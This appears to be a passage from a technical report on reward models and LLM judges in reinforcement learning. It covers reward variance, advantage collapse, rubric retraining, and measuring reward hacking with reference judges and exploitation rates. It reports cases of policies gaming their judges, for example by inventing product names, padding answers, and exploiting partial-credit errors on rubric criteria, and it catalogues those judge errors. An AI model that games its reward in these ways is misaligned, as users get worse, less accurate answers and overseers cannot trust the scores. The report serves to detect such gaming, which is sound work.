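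A scorer can also be saturated for one kind of flaw but not another. Li and colleagues grouped responses by type, with 20 in each group. Responses that invented authorities or statistics averaged 0.958 on the checklist, 0.709 on the continuous scale and 0.423 with a scorer that deducts points for flaws. The checklist gave these inventions nearly full marks but still penalised omissions, with incomplete responses averaging 0.717.

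### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and the pairs usually come from other models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues study a second quantity, *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

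$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

or half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses that the policy writes independently. Responses that the policy almost never writes hardly affect it.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise the true reward. Training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate scorer if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write and its scores differ widely only for responses the policy hardly ever writes.

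They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a strong reward model as the true reward in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranks responses. The table compares some of these six models, with all scores converted to a common scale.

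| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate scorer, which left only small gaps between its scores, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate scorers. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Of the three trained reward models in the table, the one with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy was the worst at ranking the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward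 models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause exploitation.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, including the one built to be accurate but compressed, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule. High variance doesn't make up for bad rankings. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce a larger gain in true reward.

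Most of these experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which cancels a change in the rewards' scale. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but they used it to compare public reward models across policies and did not test the compressed scorer with it. With GRPO, a small spread in rewards probably slows training less than their main experiment suggests.

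A newer comparison also found that a scorer's benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several scorers on RewardBench 2, which measures how well scorers pick out better responses, and evaluated the policies trained with them. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far above every rubric-based scorer, yet its policy came last, averaging 63.5 on eight tests. The paper's own rubrics scored only 49.2 but produced the best policy, which averaged 73.0. These figures don't show why the reward model failed. It may have been bad at telling the policy's better responses from its worse ones, or the policy may have exploited it.

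### Measures for current responses

To measure how well the scorer separates better answers from worse ones at a checkpoint, developers can have the policy write eight responses to each of the held-out prompts already used for crossed re-scoring. They then score the responses with the current scorer, using the same settings as in training, and calculate four measures.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
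|---|---|---|
| Within-group standard deviation | The spread of raw scores in each group, averaged over groups | Whether the order is right, and how much of the spread is noise |
| Tie rate | The share of pairs in a group whose scores differ by less than a chosen tolerance | Whether the answers deserve to tie, and how far apart the untied scores are |
| Share of equal-reward groups | The share of groups whose highest and lowest scores are the same | Groups that are nearly tied |
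| Pairwise accuracy | The share of pairs that the scorer orders as people do, using new labels for current responses | The size of the gaps, and errors that the labellers share with the scorer |

Scoring the same responses repeatedly shows how much of the spread in a judge's scores is noise. Suppose the average variance within a group is 0.0036 (a standard deviation of 0.06), and the variance between repeated scores of the same response is 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 0.05). If the noise is independent of quality, only 0.0011 of the variance (a standard deviation of 0.033) reflects stable differences between responses. Those differences may still reflect something irrelevant, such as length.

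Pairwise accuracy is most useful when developers report ties separately, because they can then distinguish the effects of saturation from those of unfamiliar responses. In this invented example, people label 100 pairs at each checkpoint and see a real difference in every pair.

| Checkpoint | Scorer agrees | Scorer disagrees | Scorer gives a tie | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 77% |
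| Later, after saturation | 50 | 15 | 35 | 77% |
| Later, with unfamiliar responses | 54 | 40 | 6 | 57% |

The number of correctly ranked pairs falls by about 20 in both later cases. After saturation, the scorer is about as accurate as before on the pairs where it gives the two responses different scores. With unfamiliar responses, it gives different scores in as many pairs as before, but its rankings are only slightly better than chance.

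A few hundred labels are enough to detect such a large change, but a smaller one needs many more. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, developers need about 1,250 independent pairs at each checkpoint. They should draw one pair per prompt and let labellers answer that neither response is better.

A panel of models is cheaper than human labelling. For EvoRS, Li and colleagues gave three models sets of four anonymous responses to the same prompt, combined the models' rankings by vote, and compared the combined ranking with the ranking by reward. The panel didn't see the scores or the training rubrics, and people checked how the sets had been built and blinded. But the three models may share a bias with the judge, so a smaller set of human labels is still worth having.

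### How a near-tie drives a full-size update

Suppose a judge gives seven of eight answers 1.00 and the last one 0.95. The mean is 0.99375 and the standard deviation about 0.0165, so GRPO gives the first seven an advantage of +0.38 each and the last one −2.65. If the last answer had scored 0, the mean would be 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.331, but the advantages would be the same.

| Last score | Standard deviation | Tie rate | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without dividing |
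|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.017 | 75% | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.006 and −0.044 |
| 0 | 0.331 | 75% | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |

Unless all the rewards are equal, the squared advantages in a group of eight add up to 8, however small the spread of the rewards. Of the measures in the table, only the standard deviation distinguishes the two groups, and only if the log records it before GRPO divides by it.

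A trivial judge error can therefore have a large effect. If a judge wrongly takes 0.05 off 5% of perfect answers, about 34% of groups of eight perfect answers will contain at least one that loses marks, and each of those groups will produce an update based only on noise. If the errors are random, these updates partly cancel out over many steps. If the judge always deducts 0.05 for the same harmless feature, such as a table, the updates keep pushing the policy away from tables, and when scores are saturated this can become the main thing the policy learns.

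### Advantage collapse in real runs

The usual loss and accuracy curves don't reveal advantage collapse. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that they look stable while a growing share of groups contributes nothing to training.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps and found that collapse came mainly from groups in which every response succeeded. Before training, the groups varied widely in average reward and spread. Afterwards, groups with little spread dominated, most of them with an average reward close to 1. The researchers monitored the share of advantages between −0.1 and 0.1, which rose during training. This measure detects exact ties but misses the near-tie above, because its advantages of +0.38 and −2.65 fall outside that range.

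Chen and colleagues studied collapse in a run where the rubrics were also being trained. In their scheme, EvoLM, one 8-billion-parameter model alternated between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics. They tested it on the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. The share of equal-reward groups was 32% at step 200, 27% at steps 400 and 600, 29% at step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Meanwhile, the share of rubrics in a valid format rose from 70% to 82%, with a peak of 99% in between, so better-formatted rubrics did not bring more informative rewards. The final jump in equal-reward groups is probably real, since it is a little over twice its standard error if the two samples are treated as independent, but it rests on one checkpoint.

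### RACE: deciding when the rubric needs work

Chen and colleagues concluded that the rubric should be trained when the scores stop separating answers, not on a timetable. Their system, RACE, first examines each group of eight responses:

1. It calls the group degenerate if the standard deviation of the scores is at most 0.03 or the tie rate is at least 70%. These are starting values, which change during the run.
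2. For a degenerate group, it compares the texts. It measures the share of distinct three-word sequences among all those in the eight responses, and the average distance between the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning).
3. If both are low, RACE concludes that the responses have become alike and ignores the group.
4. If the texts differ, it blames the rubric. The policy doesn't learn from this group, but RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training the rubric writer.

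The distinction is useful, but the published rule has weaknesses. Its threshold for the share of three-word sequences that are distinct is 0.05. Eight identical copies of an answer that never repeats a three-word sequence would score 0.125, so the rule would identify the rubric as the cause even for exact copies, unless the answer itself was very repetitive. The tie-rate test, at least at its starting threshold, also discards any group in which seven of the eight scores are equal, including a group with one outstanding or disastrous answer.

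The third weakness is that differently worded answers can be equally good. One of the paper's example prompts asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Eight correct derivations of 144 may share few phrases and still deserve the same score, but RACE would count their equal scores as a failure of the rubric.

A separate rule decides when to stop training the policy and train the rubric writer. At each step, RACE calculates the share of groups that have a high average score and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. When a running average of this share reaches 40%, the rubric phase begins. The model writes eight new rubrics for each saved pair of responses, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores both responses with each rubric. If $m$ is the new gap between them and $m_{\text{old}}$ the old one, the rubric's reward is

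$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The new rubric earns more reward for a wider score gap between two answers, up to a limit, and loses reward for reversing their order. If the old gap was 0.02, a new gap of 0.05 is enough for the full reward. The order comes from the old rubric, so if that rubric scored the worse answer higher, the new one is rewarded for widening the gap in the wrong direction. The phase ends when the average rubric reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average for the previous five.

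All the methods trained for 500 policy steps. RACE needed 200 rubric steps where fixed alternation used 500.

| Version | Policy's average on eight tests | Rubrics on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Fixed alternation (EvoLM) | 71.3 | 46.0 |
| RACE, policy learns from every group | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| RACE, rubric trained on randomly chosen cases | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| RACE with fixed 50-step phases | 71.3 | 44.3 |
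| RACE with thresholds that never change | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| RACE, aiming to discard 10% of groups instead of 20% | 71.4 | not reported |
| RACE with shorter phases | 71.4 | not reported |

RACE beat fixed alternation on all eight tests, but modest changes to the settings removed nearly all of its advantage (last two rows). Most of the loss in the 10% version came from one reasoning test, on which it scored 63.8 instead of 72.3. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the other methods' results from earlier reports.

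RACE did not stop the scores from bunching together. Over the whole run, 24.5% of groups had equal rewards, with no upward trend, but the average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 at step 50 to 0.064 at step 700. That average counts equal-reward groups as zeros. Without them, it fell from about 0.096 to 0.082, so scores were getting closer together even in the groups that still had some spread. The share of equal-reward groups would not have shown this. Chen and colleagues compare the 24.5% with 27% to 44% under fixed alternation, but the comparison is rough because the 24.5% comes from training groups and the other figures come from 100 fixed prompts.

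The share of groups that RACE discards is no better as a warning sign, because RACE adjusts its thresholds to target 20%. It could not reach this target because 24.5% of groups were exactly tied. Under the published formulas, it would have kept relaxing the thresholds until it discarded little besides exact ties. Exact ties have zero advantages anyway, so it is unclear why learning from every group lowered the policy's average by 2.2 points. Near-ties early in the run may have caused the drop.

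### Judges facing responses from newer models

RACE looks for scores that are too close together, so it can't detect a judge that confidently prefers the wrong answer. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge does this when the responses come from stronger models than the ones whose responses it was trained on.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three base models as judges, each with three training methods, once on weak responses and once on strong ones. The responses were answers to competition mathematics problems with known solutions. The weak ones came from four older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the strong ones came from five mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed just by recognising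 the better model. The judge had to pick the correct response in both orders of presentation.

All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong responses than on weak ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of that drop may be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing judges on the same strong responses is a fairer test of whether the training data had become outdated. Judges trained on strong responses beat those trained on weak ones in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

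The two measures can differ a great deal for the same judge. Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to imitate good verdicts, lost 4.1 points when judging strong responses. Training it on strong responses instead recovered only 0.3 points, so outdated data was apparently not its main problem. When the same base model was trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts, it lost 5.5 points, and training on strong responses gained 7.0.

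Further training an existing judge on strong responses also helped. For the three DPO judges, it reduced the drop from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. Training on strong responses also sacrifices little accuracy on older, weak ones. On weak responses, judges trained on strong ones scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on weak ones.

Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem for judges than unfamiliar responses. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new responses and found that accuracy was lower on questions missing from the judge's training data than on questions it included in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. Developers should therefore collect fresh labels both on prompts from the training run and on held-out prompts, since a judge may do well on one set and badly on the other.

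These experiments used different models to represent change over time, whereas a training run updates a single policy using its own judge's scores. That policy may drift towards the responses the judge gets wrong, and accuracy could then fall further. It may also change so little that the judge stays as accurate as before. The tasks also had known answers, so the numbers won't carry over directly to medical advice or essays.

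### When low variance is harmless

Equal scores are correct when the answers are equally good. If the policy has solved a prompt, the scorer should give all eight answers full marks, and the group's zero advantages do no harm. In Chen and colleagues' run, every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the equal-reward groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%, so failure on hard prompts explains very few of the ties. But a lenient judge or a successful exploit can also produce high-scoring ties.

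Four checks can help distinguish solved prompts from a scorer that has stopped working:

1. **Compare tied answers.** People read pairs from high-scoring tied groups without seeing the scores. If the prompts are solved, they should find both answers good and mostly report no real difference. If they often prefer one, the scorer is missing something.
2. **Damage a good answer.** Developers copy a response with full marks, change the dose or delete an essential warning, and score it again. A working scorer should take marks off.
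3. **Try harder prompts.** The policy answers more difficult prompts of the same kind. If the scores spread out again and their order agrees with fresh labels, the scorer still works and the old prompts were too easy.
4. **Score the near-ties twice.** If small gaps change direction between passes, they are noise, and GRPO should not be learning from them.

The first check takes more resources than the second, but it can expose problems nobody expected, including an exploit that all eight answers share. The second covers only the defects that developers think to insert.

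Even harmless ties waste computation. RACE scored 512 responses per policy step, so with 24.5% of groups tied, about 125 of those responses gave the policy no training signal. If the ties come from solved prompts, developers can replace those prompts without changing the scorer. They should then remeasure the judge's false-positive rate on the harder prompts that remain.

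## Detecting exploitation with a stronger reference judge

To detect exploitation, developers have a reference judge, often a panel of strong models, grade the same answers as the training judge. The training judge's scores can't reveal exploitation, because exploited answers are the ones it overrates. If its scores keep rising while the reference judge's level off or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The check fails when both judges make the same mistake, which has happened in at least one experiment.

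### Gold reward models

An early version of this check used only human preference data. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues (2022) split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy with one reward model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, increases in the policy's score from the first model no longer led to increases in its score from the second.

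In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises a proxy reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. Because they defined true quality as the gold score, they could see when it began to fall.

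They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

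Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is about 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20). By $d = 12.2$ the gain has disappeared, although the proxy score may still be rising.

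Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the KL penalty, so a higher penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Lambert's account is more favourable to the penalty, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

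They also worked out how much of the gap between proxy and gold reward could come from noise alone. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers that score 1 higher on the proxy then raises the true reward by only 0.5, so the gap widens but the true reward never falls. Since the gold reward did fall, this kind of noise can't have been the only cause. A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than a falling reference score.

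### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

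$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, the limit grows with the square root of $K$, much as in the earlier curves. Beyond that point the preference data is the bottleneck, and moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the square-root-logarithmic form well ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). However, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of the starting policy, so the exact limits may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

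A real training run has no gold model. Developers have to use a reference judge that is better than the training judge but still makes mistakes, so they need to check the reference judge as well.

### The current procedure

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a detailed example of how to do this. With a few additions, their method has six steps:

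1. Use a fixed set of held-out prompts, such as those for crossed re-scoring.
2. Choose reference judges from different model families than the training judge. Give them the same rubric, and combine their verdicts into a score by the same formula, so that only the judges differ.
3. Have the policy answer every prompt at regular checkpoints, and grade the answers with both the training judge and the reference judges.
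4. Compare the two sets of verdicts for each prompt and each criterion, as well as on average.
5. Ask the reference judges to compare the policy's answers with the original model's, this time without the rubric.
6. Have people label a random sample of answers, including some that all the judges liked.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. Each judge grades an answer on all the criteria in one call, so 20 checkpoints would take 18,000 panel calls, while the training judge in their medical runs graded about a million answers. Frontier models cost more per call, however. For teams that can't afford them, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, a warning signal that needs no reference judge.

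The *proxy–reference gap* is the training judge's average score minus the reference judge's. Growth in this gap is the warning sign, since its starting value mostly reflects which judge is stricter. For example, if the training judge's average rises from 0.50 to 0.78 while the reference judge's rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.32.

Developers should also avoid repeatedly using the reference score to choose training settings. Each choice favors settings that produce answers the reference judge scores highly, including answers it overrates, so the reference judge gradually becomes a second training judge.

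### How much a human-labelled sample can show

Suppose people review 100 random cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the reference judge rejected it, and they find that the reference judge was wrong in 20. Its estimated error rate in such cases is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. If there are 1,000 such cases in total, that interval implies that about 710 to 870 of them are real errors by the training judge.

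That is precise enough to show that most flagged cases are real, but not to follow a trend. If people found 20 errors in 100 cases at one checkpoint and 30 in 100 at the next, the difference could easily be chance. With 80 errors in 400 labels, the interval narrows to about 16% to 24%. These figures assume independent cases, so developers should take only one criterion from each answer.

A sample of disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the judges share. For those, people also have to review criteria that both judges accepted.

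### The exploitation rate

Averages mix credit that the policy earned before training with credit it has just learned to collect. Mahmoud and colleagues look only at new credit. For each criterion $c$ of each prompt, let $N_c = 1$ if the training judge accepts the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_c = 1$ if all three panel members reject it now, and 0 otherwise. If $w_c$ is the criterion's weight in the rubric, the *exploitation rate* is

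$$\frac{\sum_c w_c N_c J_c}{\sum_c w_c N_c}$$

It is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. Here is an invented case with one prompt and five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now | $N$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
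| C | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | Met | Not met | 0 of 3 | 0 | 1 |

The newly credited criteria are B, C and D, with a total weight of 9. The panel unanimously rejects only C, with a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. If two rejections out of three were enough, D would count too and the rate would be 5/9, or 56%.

Criterion A doesn't count because the training judge already gave credit for it earlier, although the policy still receives 5 undeserved points for it. Developers should also calculate the same share over everything the training judge accepts now, to see how much of the current reward is undeserved. Here it is 8/14, or 57%.

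The exploitation rate can rise because the policy gains fewer deserved credits, even if it gains no more undeserved ones. Suppose the policy gains 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones between two checkpoints, for a rate of 40%. If learning then slows and it gains only 20 deserved credits but another 40 undeserved ones, the rate rises to 67%. Plotting both counts alongside the rate shows which of them changed.

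The rate will also be above zero for a policy that isn't changing. When a policy answers the same prompt twice, some criteria fail the first time and pass the second, and some of those passes are judge errors. Developers can measure this baseline by having one checkpoint answer every prompt twice and treating the two sets of answers as if they came from successive checkpoints.

### Weak and strong training judges

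Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Before training, they compared both judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
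| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both domains while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The growing exploitation rate therefore reflects slower real learning as well as any increase in undeserved credit. In the medical task, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started from about the same exploitation rate and showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

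HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, gave a similar result. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (19% when calculated from the paper's table, although the text gives a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. The weak judge's policy still ended well above its starting point, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the decline.

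Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a case counts only if the whole panel rejects the criterion. Their check against human experts makes this less certain. They measured macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights passes and failures equally, on about 3,200 expert labels per domain. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Their unanimous rejections scored about 80, as did GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

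By this measure, the strong training judge was as accurate as the panel used to check it. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in that judge's runs may therefore be panel errors. The evidence that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini exploited its judge is stronger, because GPT-4o-mini was less accurate by the experts' labels and the exploitation rate rose over time. The expert labels covered other rubrics and answers from older models, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy in the training runs. Each configuration was also run only once.

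### Three kinds of judge error

GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had failed on each of 53,447 exploited criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a maximum daily amount, but the answer gives only the dose |
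| The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for avoiding a drug, but the answer only advises avoiding it |
| The judge accepts a related point in place of the exact one | 29.4% | The criterion requires a warning about kidney damage, but the answer mentions side effects in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of judging by rubric. The method may also partly explain the similarity, because GPT-5.4 was told in every case that the training judge had failed, and it was on the panel whose verdict determined what counted as a failure.

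These errors look different from the empty answers and stray symbols in an audit of known tricks. An answer that gives the dose but not the maximum looks like any other incomplete answer, so no pattern detector would flag it.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even perfect judging can't make up for gaps in a rubric, such as the one that only required an answer to name Paris. Reference judges won't expose these gaps if they use the same rubric, so they have to compare answers without it.

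Mahmoud and colleagues did this for 500 medical prompts, using the policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The paper's table, which covers the 432 prompts without ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those 432 prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when it had the rubric and the original model's answer when it didn't.

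The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Adding material is a reliable way to satisfy such a rubric, but the extra material also contained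 more false claims.

The rubric-free comparison may have exaggerated the preference for the original model, because its instructions asked for a separate rating of conciseness and told the judges to place a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions, because all three judges reported it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal on medical questions with different judges.

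Overall quality still fell when the strong judge replaced the weak one in training, but by less: 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it can miss this failure. Its criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on errors and prohibitions, and the reversal on its prompts was smaller. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 57% when judging without it. A rising HealthBench score therefore doesn't prove that answers improved overall.

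Taken together, the three sets of scores point to different faults:

| Training judge with rubric | Reference judge with rubric | Reference judge without rubric | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Prefers the trained model | The answers improved, or all the judges share an error |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Prefers the original model | The training judge wrongly accepts criteria |
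| Rises | Rises | Prefers the original model | The rubric omits something important |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Prefers the trained model | The answers improved in ways the rubric doesn't cover, or the reference judge is misreading the criteria |

The two faults can also occur together, as they did in the runs with the weak judge.

### What averages hide

A rising average reference score can hide much worse responses to some prompts. If the score rises by 0.05 on 240 of 300 prompts and falls by 0.15 on the other 60, the average still rises by 0.01.

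*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies each prompt by how its scores change from one checkpoint to the next. The study used small policies, about the size of GPT-2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main reference judge and GPT-4o-mini the second, and both rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The counts below come from PPO training without a KL penalty, the setup with the highest share of reward hacking.

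| Reward model's score | Main reference judge's score | Abahana's name | Cases out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed | 126 |

A separate label, "evaluator gaming", marks cases where the two reference judges' ratings move in opposite directions. In one reward-hacking case, a user asked about tax software. The earlier answer named real products, and the later one made some up. The reward model's score rose from −0.38 to −0.20, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

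In 3 of 12 training set-ups, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but never in the averages. In one of these set-ups, 12 of 128 prompt-level changes (9%) counted as reward hacking, but the reward model's average score had fallen at both steps.

These labels are much noisier than their names suggest. In the table, both scores moved in 120 cases. The reward model's score rose in 63 of these and the judge's fell in 64, so about 34 cases would show both changes even if the two scores were unrelated. Abahana counted 37. This gives little reason to think that the policy was systematically exploiting the reward model. It doesn't show that the reward model was good, though, since its score barely predicted whether the judge would rate an answer higher.

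The rule also counts very small changes, and each judge rated each answer only once. When Abahana required a change of at least 0.2, reward-hacking cases across all set-ups fell from 127 to 86, and none remained in the averages. The study covered only 64 prompts and had no human labels.

Comparing results prompt by prompt is still useful, but the threshold should exceed the differences that appear when the judges score the same answer twice. Developers should compare the number of "reward up, judge down" cases with the number expected by chance, as above. The best prompts for people to read are those that show this pattern at several checkpoints.

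Abahana also tried to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. A simple model found 79% of them, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. The model was tested on prompts it had seen in training, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Errors that both judges share

The most serious weakness of a reference judge is that the policy may learn to fool it too, even without training on its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language models as judges. GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge and graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its grades, then used those judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

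Some of the small judges gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. For comparison, others learned from the grades alone through reinforcement learning.

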